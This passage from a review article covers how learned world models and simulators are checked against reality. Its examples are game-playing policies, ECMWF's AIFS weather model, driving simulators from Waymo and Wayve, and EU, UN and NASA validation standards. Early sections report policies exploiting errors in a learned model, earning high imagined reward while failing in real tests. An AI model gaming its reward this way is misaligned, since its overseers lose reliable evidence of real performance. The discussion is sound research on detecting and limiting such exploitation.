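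In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) trained a policy inside a learned version of a battle game with ten heroes, using imagined episodes of 1,400 steps. Without safeguards, the policy repeatedly climbed to about 30 wins in 60 real games, then collapsed to no more than eight after another four to six updates. During one such collapse, no measure taken inside the learned game tracked real wins. The correlation for imagined reward was 0.23, and none exceeded 0.37 in absolute value. Kills and deaths in real games did track wins, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.82, because the policy was learning to avoid fights.

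The learned game predicted how often defensive towers would fall accurately on its training data, but on the final policy's own games it predicted 1.79 times as many falls as really happened. Continual retraining on the newest real games cut this ratio to 1.16. To isolate the effect, Kieto trained the same starting policy in both versions of the model. The policy won 49.0 percent of real games after training in the old version and 58.2 percent after training in the new one. With the full method, which also kept the policy close to the best version found so far, it won 70.2 percent. It never won from the other side of the map, where the game's standard opponent also never beats itself. The project used about 46,000 real games, mostly to choose between versions of the policy, and running that many trials on a robot would be infeasible.

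The gap between predicted and real reward can be small over short horizons. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference on a simulated swinging task and suggests that short predictions and replanning at every step kept errors from building up. In a simulated navigation task, *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that predicted reward exceeded real reward by 2.05 to 2.19 for 10-step plans and by 2.41 to 2.56 for 30-step plans. Much of this gap probably comes from the method's value estimates, which are optimistic by design, rather than from planners exploiting the model's errors. The gap was nearly the same for planners that sample plans at random as for those that follow the model's gradients, which might be expected to exploit errors most.

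Penalizing uncertainty can limit exploitation if the penalty is the right size. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, trained walking policies for a four-legged robot with a variant of MOPO. With a penalty weight of 0.5 or less, the policies earned high rewards in the model but failed badly outside it, often colliding with things or not walking at all. Choosing the weight by imagined reward alone would have favoured these low values. With a weight of 2.0 or more, the policies were too cautious to learn much.

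Other methods change how the policy uses the model. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts many imagined episodes close to the decisive moment of a task, so that errors have less time to build up. Partway through training, it also collects new episodes with the improved policy and retrains the video model on them. In the LIBERO simulator, which stood in for reality, this raised a weak policy's average success rate from 40.5 to 69.5 percent. An earlier method, WMPO, reached 50.9 percent with the same number of reference episodes and brought no improvement on the longest tasks. WoVR also uses a larger video model, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from limiting exploitation.

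*HaWMPO* (2026) compares training methods more fairly, because each video model is trained only once and then stays fixed. Penalising imagined episodes that appeared to be hallucinated gave an average success rate of 63.7 percent, compared with 60.9 percent for WoVR under the same restriction and 56.8 percent for WMPO. The best penalty strength differed between groups of tasks, so a developer would still need outcomes from outside the model to choose it.

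## Experience in service and the rules for trusting simulation

Weather forecasters find out within days whether a prediction was right, so they have an unusually full record of how a learned model behaves in daily use. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put its learned model, AIFS Single, into service in February 2025. AIFS ENS, which produces 51 versions of each forecast to show the range of possible outcomes, followed in July. Both run alongside ECMWF's physics-based model, the IFS. AIFS isn't a learned environment in the full sense, because no policy acts inside it, but it forecasts by rollout in six-hour steps, so errors can build up as they do in a learned environment.

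### How ECMWF checks AIFS

ECMWF compares its forecasts with two kinds of reference. One is the analysis, a best estimate of the state of the atmosphere that combines observations with a physics-based model. The other is direct measurement by weather balloons, ground stations and ocean buoys. A common score is the anomaly correlation, which in its simplest form is

$$\mathrm{ACC} = \frac{\sum (f-c)(a-c)}{\sqrt{\sum (f-c)^2\,\sum (a-c)^2}},$$

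where f is the forecast, a the analysis and c the usual value for that place and date. Subtracting c means that a model gets no credit for predicting that January is cold. ECMWF tracks how many days ahead a forecast can look before this correlation falls below 80 percent. If one model reaches that point eight hours later than another, it has a lead of a third of a day.

*Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) shows the learned models ahead of the IFS by about that much, which is also about how far the IFS leads other centres' models. *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that AIFS errors were typically 5 to 15 percent lower than those of the IFS for forecasts several days ahead. AIFS rain forecasts were about 10 percent better, equivalent to a gain of half a day to a day in lead time.

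Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS Single 1.1.0*, report a larger lead of 12 to 24 hours, but for the weather of 2023. The choice of year probably explains part of the difference, because 2023 came right after the model's training data ended and before the IFS received its large upgrade of November 2024. Haiden and colleagues note that the lead of learned models tends to shrink without retraining on recent analyses. Moldovan and colleagues also found that most of the new version's gain in predicting the upper atmosphere came from additional years of data, not from changes to the model. A measured accuracy therefore applies to a particular period, even though the laws of the atmosphere are stable. A robot's learned environment may go out of date sooner, because its gripper wears and its cameras get replaced.

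The analysis is convenient to score against, but it isn't independent of the forecasts. AIFS starts each forecast from ECMWF's own analysis, and Moldovan and colleagues scored most of its forecasts against later analyses. If the analysis were always a degree too warm over some desert, a forecast with the same error would look perfect. Measurements from ground stations guard against this, and AIFS also did well against them for temperature and wind. Station measurements are also a fairer test of smooth forecasts. A forecast that puts a storm in slightly the wrong place is penalized twice, once where it predicted the storm and once where the storm occurred. Blurring the storm reduces the penalty. Haiden and colleagues point out that in the tropics smoothness helps less when forecasts are scored against observations.

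### Storms that are too weak

Blurring does the most harm in forecasts of the most dangerous weather. AIFS predicts the positions of tropical cyclones better than the IFS but makes the storms too weak. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reports that the peak winds AIFS predicted for the cyclones of 2025 were on average almost 29 knots (54 kilometres per hour) too low. For storms that strengthened rapidly, the typical error was about 70 knots.

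This failure differs from the one in the withheld-cyclone experiment, because the AIFS training data included strong cyclones. Maier-Gerber and colleagues attribute it to the grid, whose points are too far apart to represent the storm's core, and to the training method, which rewards predicting an average of the possible outcomes. The error is regular enough for a second model to learn. They trained such a model, still a prototype, on storms from 2016 to 2024 and tested it on storms from 2025. It reduced the average bias to about 2 knots and the error for rapidly strengthening storms to about 23 knots.

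The pattern also appears outside the tropics and in models other than AIFS. *Northern Hemisphere Midlatitude Cyclone Intensity Biases in Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (Dacre, Charlton-Perez and colleagues, 2026) followed more than 1,000 cyclones through one winter in seven learned models. The models predicted the storms' tracks about as accurately as the IFS for up to ten days, but had a persistent bias in intensity. Moldovan and colleagues found a similar problem with rain in AIFS, which forecasts too few days with more than 10 millimetres and does worse than the IFS on those days.

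### Records, and how to score them

Researchers still disagree about whether learned models can predict weather more extreme than any in their training data, and much of the dispute is about scoring. A study of record-breaking weather by Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind *WorldFailBench*, found that three learned models underestimated how often records are broken and by how much. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond the record* that each of these models gives a single forecast, trained to be the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38 or 43 degrees. The ideal average forecast is 39, but it will seem 4 degrees too low if evaluators look only at the days that reached 43.

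*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) confirms that physics-based models usually score better when only the extremes that occurred are counted, while learned models score better when false alarms carry a larger penalty. Similarly, in robotics, an evaluator who tests a video model only on recordings in which the cup fell will prefer a model in which cups always fall.

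Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore scored every case, whether or not a record was set. They compared four learned models that forecast a range of outcomes with the physics-based IFS ensemble, which does the same, over land in 2022. The learned models predicted heat and cold records better at almost every lead time from two to ten days. As the threshold moved further beyond the old record, their advantage grew for heat but shrank for wind.

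*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* reports that 39 to 45 percent of heat records were hotter than every version of the IFS forecast, compared with 9 to 17 percent for the learned model WeatherNext 2. But a standard statistical correction reduced the IFS figure to 9 to 16 percent, so much of the gap came from IFS forecasts that covered too narrow a range.

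The two papers disagree about the IFS. One found that it predicts too many of the most extreme heat records, and the other found that it predicts too few records overall. They used different thresholds and different reference estimates of the true temperature, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that changing only the reference could reverse the ranking of models that give a single forecast. Neither paper tested AIFS, so their results are evidence about what other learned weather models can do. The weak cyclones in AIFS remain a known fault.

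### A fault that the averages missed

The physics-based model's equations relate its quantities to each other, but AIFS has to learn these relationships. An early version sometimes predicted negative rain, and it also predicted more rain from convection (the rising of warm air) than in total. Moldovan and colleagues fixed both errors by changing the network's last layer, which now replaces negative rainfall with zero and predicts convective rain as a fraction between 0 and 1 of the total. An otherwise identical model without the limit on total rain did about as well as the old version, so most of the improvement in rain forecasts came from this change. The limits don't make the model conserve mass or energy. ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues*, a public list of faults, also includes forecasts of rain without cloud.

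The most instructive entry on that list is a fault that appeared in service. At certain points, including one in the English Fens and another in southern Mongolia, AIFS predicted rain day after day under clear skies, usually 1 or 2 millimetres a day but sometimes as much as 25. Pinnington (2026), in *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction*, calls this "rain pox" and traces it to two causes. AIFS had learned a false link from soil moisture to rain, although the effect runs mainly from rain to soil moisture. Then a new version of the IFS, which supplies the starting conditions, changed the soil-moisture values, and the false link began to affect AIFS's forecasts.

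ECMWF corrected the soil-moisture fields and retrained AIFS with the weight on soil moisture reduced by a factor of 100, and the spots disappeared. The repaired model was otherwise about as accurate as the faulty one, so the usual average scores barely differed. A test on old weather might also have missed the fault, because the old soil-moisture values had not triggered it. Forecasters noticed it because they look at maps every day. A learned environment for robots could contain a similar false link that stays hidden until someone changes the camera's colour settings, and far fewer people would be checking its output.

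ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* lists false patterns that can appear over high ground such as the Andes about ten days into a forecast, and too wide a spread between the model's 51 forecasts for several quantities. ECMWF replaced this model with a second version in May 2026, so evidence about the first version applies to the second only where someone has repeated the test.

### What Waymo and Wayve say about their simulators

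Driving companies have no such daily check on their learned simulators, because a simulated drive usually has no real counterpart. Their public claims are also much less specific than ECMWF's. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in the United States, describes a learned simulator called the Waymo World Model. It says a more efficient version can simulate longer scenes, such as steering around a stopped vehicle on a freeway, with "high realism and fidelity". The company presents rare and otherwise impossible scenes as a more rigorous safety benchmark for its driving system.

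The British company Wayve makes a stronger claim for its simulator, GAIA-3. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, early studies show that test results in GAIA-3 closely match real driving results and that the simulator has cut the rejection rate of synthetic tests fivefold.

Neither statement gives a quantity, an error or a set of conditions. "Closely mirror" could mean that GAIA-3 ranks versions of the driving system correctly, that it predicts their failure rates, or that it predicts the situations in which they fail. A lower rejection rate means more of the generated tests are usable by whatever standard Wayve applies, but it is weak evidence that a car would behave the same way on the road. To support either company's claim, an outsider would need paired results like those in *Sim2Val*, with the number of driving systems, roads and weather conditions stated.

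Public benchmarks offer some outside evidence, though on older models. In *WorldLens* (2025), people rated the overall realism of videos from six driving models. The average scores ran from 2.06 to 2.32 out of 10, so these models were far from convincing. At least three-quarters of each model's ratings were 2, the lowest score anyone gave, so the small differences between the averages come from a minority of videos.

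A convincing simulated video can still contain errors of geometry, physics or behavior. The distance to the car ahead may differ between the front and side cameras. A car may stop on wet asphalt in the distance it would need on dry asphalt. A driver in the next lane may never make room for a merging car, which makes a cautious driving system look worse than it is. A single rating of realism doesn't separate these errors and may miss all three, so a developer who wants to test braking has to measure stopping distances. In the *WorldArena* benchmarks, robot models can rank differently on visual quality and accuracy of motion.

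### Waymo's freeway closures

Service on public roads can reveal limits that remain after testing. On November 5, 2026, three driverless Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11. Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in every market that had them. The company said the Route 101 encounters involved no injuries or collisions.

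Waymo already knew about the problem. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that freeway rides in California began in November 2025, stopped in May 2026 after similar incidents, and resumed in July. During the pause, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars because their software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The November incidents came after these corrections.

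This case shows that a correction to a driving system can seem to work and then fail in the same kind of situation. Construction zones vary in their signs, lights, cones and lane layouts, so a few successful tests after a repair cover only a small part of that variation. The case is not evidence of a fault in Waymo's simulator. A car can misread a row of cones even if the simulator would reproduce every cone perfectly, and we can't tell from the incidents whether simulated tests had predicted the failure, missed it or never included such a closure.

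Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, cites the company's figures for its overall safety record: 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers and 95 percent fewer serious ones. These figures are compatible with the freeway ban because ordinary driving dominates an average over many miles.

Suppose human drivers would have 250 injury crashes in 100 million miles and driverless cars have 50, a reduction of 80 percent. Suppose also that one mile in 10,000 passes a construction closure, or 10,000 miles in all. At the human rate, those miles would produce 0.025 crashes. If the driverless cars were 20 times as dangerous as people there, they would produce 0.5. That difference would change the overall reduction by only about 0.2 percentage points. If the cars had no crashes in those 10,000 miles, the upper limit from the rule of three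 would still be 120 times the human rate.

Crash counts also leave out near misses. The three cars on Route 101 hit nobody, but the regulator judged their behaviour an imminent hazard to road workers. To learn how well its cars handle closures, a company has to count how often they meet one and how often they respond correctly. The same applies to other conditions that caused trouble in service, such as the flooded streets and stopped school buses that CBS News lists. Each could become a test in a simulator, provided that someone first checks the simulator against real examples of it.

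### What the law requires of a simulated test

Regulators must decide how much a simulated result may count towards approving a vehicle. In the European Union, the main text is *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. Part 4 of one of its annexes sets out how to assess whether the simulation tools, which it calls a "virtual toolchain", are credible enough to use in validation, and what the manufacturer must document.

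Validas' *Digital Twin Qualification*, a guide from a company that helps others qualify software tools, summarises the main steps. Code verification checks that the program does what its designers intended, and calculation verification checks that the numerical errors are small. Validation then compares the results with the real world. The order matters because a simulator with a programming error can match a few real tests by luck.

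The regulation sets parameters for traffic scenarios, such as another car cutting into the lane, a stationary obstacle that appears when the car ahead moves aside, or parking. The authority has to assess whether the manufacturer's safety concept covers the relevant scenarios and hazards, and whether the toolchain's results are valid. A manufacturer therefore has to connect the simulator's evidence to the situations where it wants to use the results. Part 5 adds reporting in service, so the collection of evidence continues after approval.

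Rules for the rest of the world are newer. In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The two parallel texts are a UN Regulation, numbered 185 in its final draft, and a Global Technical Regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the second requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, test the vehicle virtually, on a track and on real roads, and keep monitoring vehicles after release. They must also write a safety case, a documented argument that the system can handle the whole driving task.

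Under such a rule, simulation is one of three kinds of test, and the other two can expose its errors. If a car stops in 30 metres in the simulator but 38 on the track, the assessor has reason to doubt every simulated stop at that speed. By May 2026, negotiators had also drafted a guidance document that explains the rules without adding obligations. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the texts but calls them the beginning of a framework rather than a final validation of the technology.

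### NASA's scale from 0 to 4

NASA's rules are older and apply to simulations of any kind. The current edition is the *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024). Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?* counts 43 requirements, which a project can adapt to the risk of relying on the result. The standard grades evidence on a scale from 0 (insufficient) to 4. For validation, level 4 means all of the simulation's outputs agree well with data from the real system across its full operation.

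A scale like this shows when a simulator has excellent code but has barely been compared with reality, which a single overall grade would hide. ESRD, an engineering software company, explains that the standard requires separate assessments of the model's capability and of the results obtained with it. The results need their own assessment because a good model can give a bad answer when someone uses it outside its domain. NASA's guidance on an earlier edition of the standard requires whoever uses the simulation to document what was done, or to state clearly that nothing was done.

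For the cup policy, such a statement might read: "In 60 paired trials with cups of 100 to 300 grams, the handle within 20 degrees of the arm and rollouts of up to eight seconds, the predicted success rate was 4 percentage points too high, with a 95 percent interval from 6 points too low to 14 too high. No one tested wet cups." The last sentence may be the most useful one for someone who plans to use the policy near a sink, where cups are often wet.

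### Where a learned environment fits badly

Much of this practice developed around hand-written simulators, whose parameters have physical meanings, such as the friction between tyre and road. An assessor can compare each parameter with a measurement, and vary it to see how much the result changes. In a learned video model, no single weight represents friction, so the assessor has to test the model's behaviour instead of checking its parameters.

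| What the assessor checks | Simulator written by hand | Learned video model |
|---|---|---|
| Physical values | Compare friction or mass with a measurement | Measure stopping distances in the generated videos |
| Numerical error | Shorten the time step and see whether the result settles | Compare rollouts of different lengths with recordings |
| Sensitivity | Change the friction and run again | Show a wet road and compare the change with a real test |
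| Valid range | State the range of each value | State the tested scenes, including combinations and gaps |
| Updates | Review the changed code, then repeat the affected tests | Repeat all the tests, since retraining can change anything |

Some of these replacements are weaker than the originals. Code verification can establish that the network runs as designed, but the network may still have learned a false causal relation, such as wet soil causing rain. Sensitivity is also harder to test. A video model may draw a shiny road but show the car braking as if the road were dry, much as DreamerV3's rollouts stayed the same when the ground became slippery. The assessor then learns that something is wrong but has no friction value to correct.

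A video model may also fail to reproduce a scenario's parameters exactly. If a test calls for a car to cut in 10 metres ahead, a hand-written simulator puts it there, but a video model may put it at 8 metres or 13. Someone therefore has to measure the gap in the generated scene before the result can count as a test of that scenario.

NASA's highest level is probably out of reach for a model that outputs whole videos, since every pixel is an output. The practical alternative is to name a few quantities, such as stopping distance or whether a cup stays on the shelf, and claim validity only for those. NASA's revised handbook for the standard (2026) includes guidance on applying it to AI models.

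Assessors also have to record the exact version of the learned environment their evidence covers and the source of its inputs. The rain pox appeared when another system changed the data it supplied to AIFS. An assessor who had recorded only the version of AIFS would have had no reason to reassess the model.
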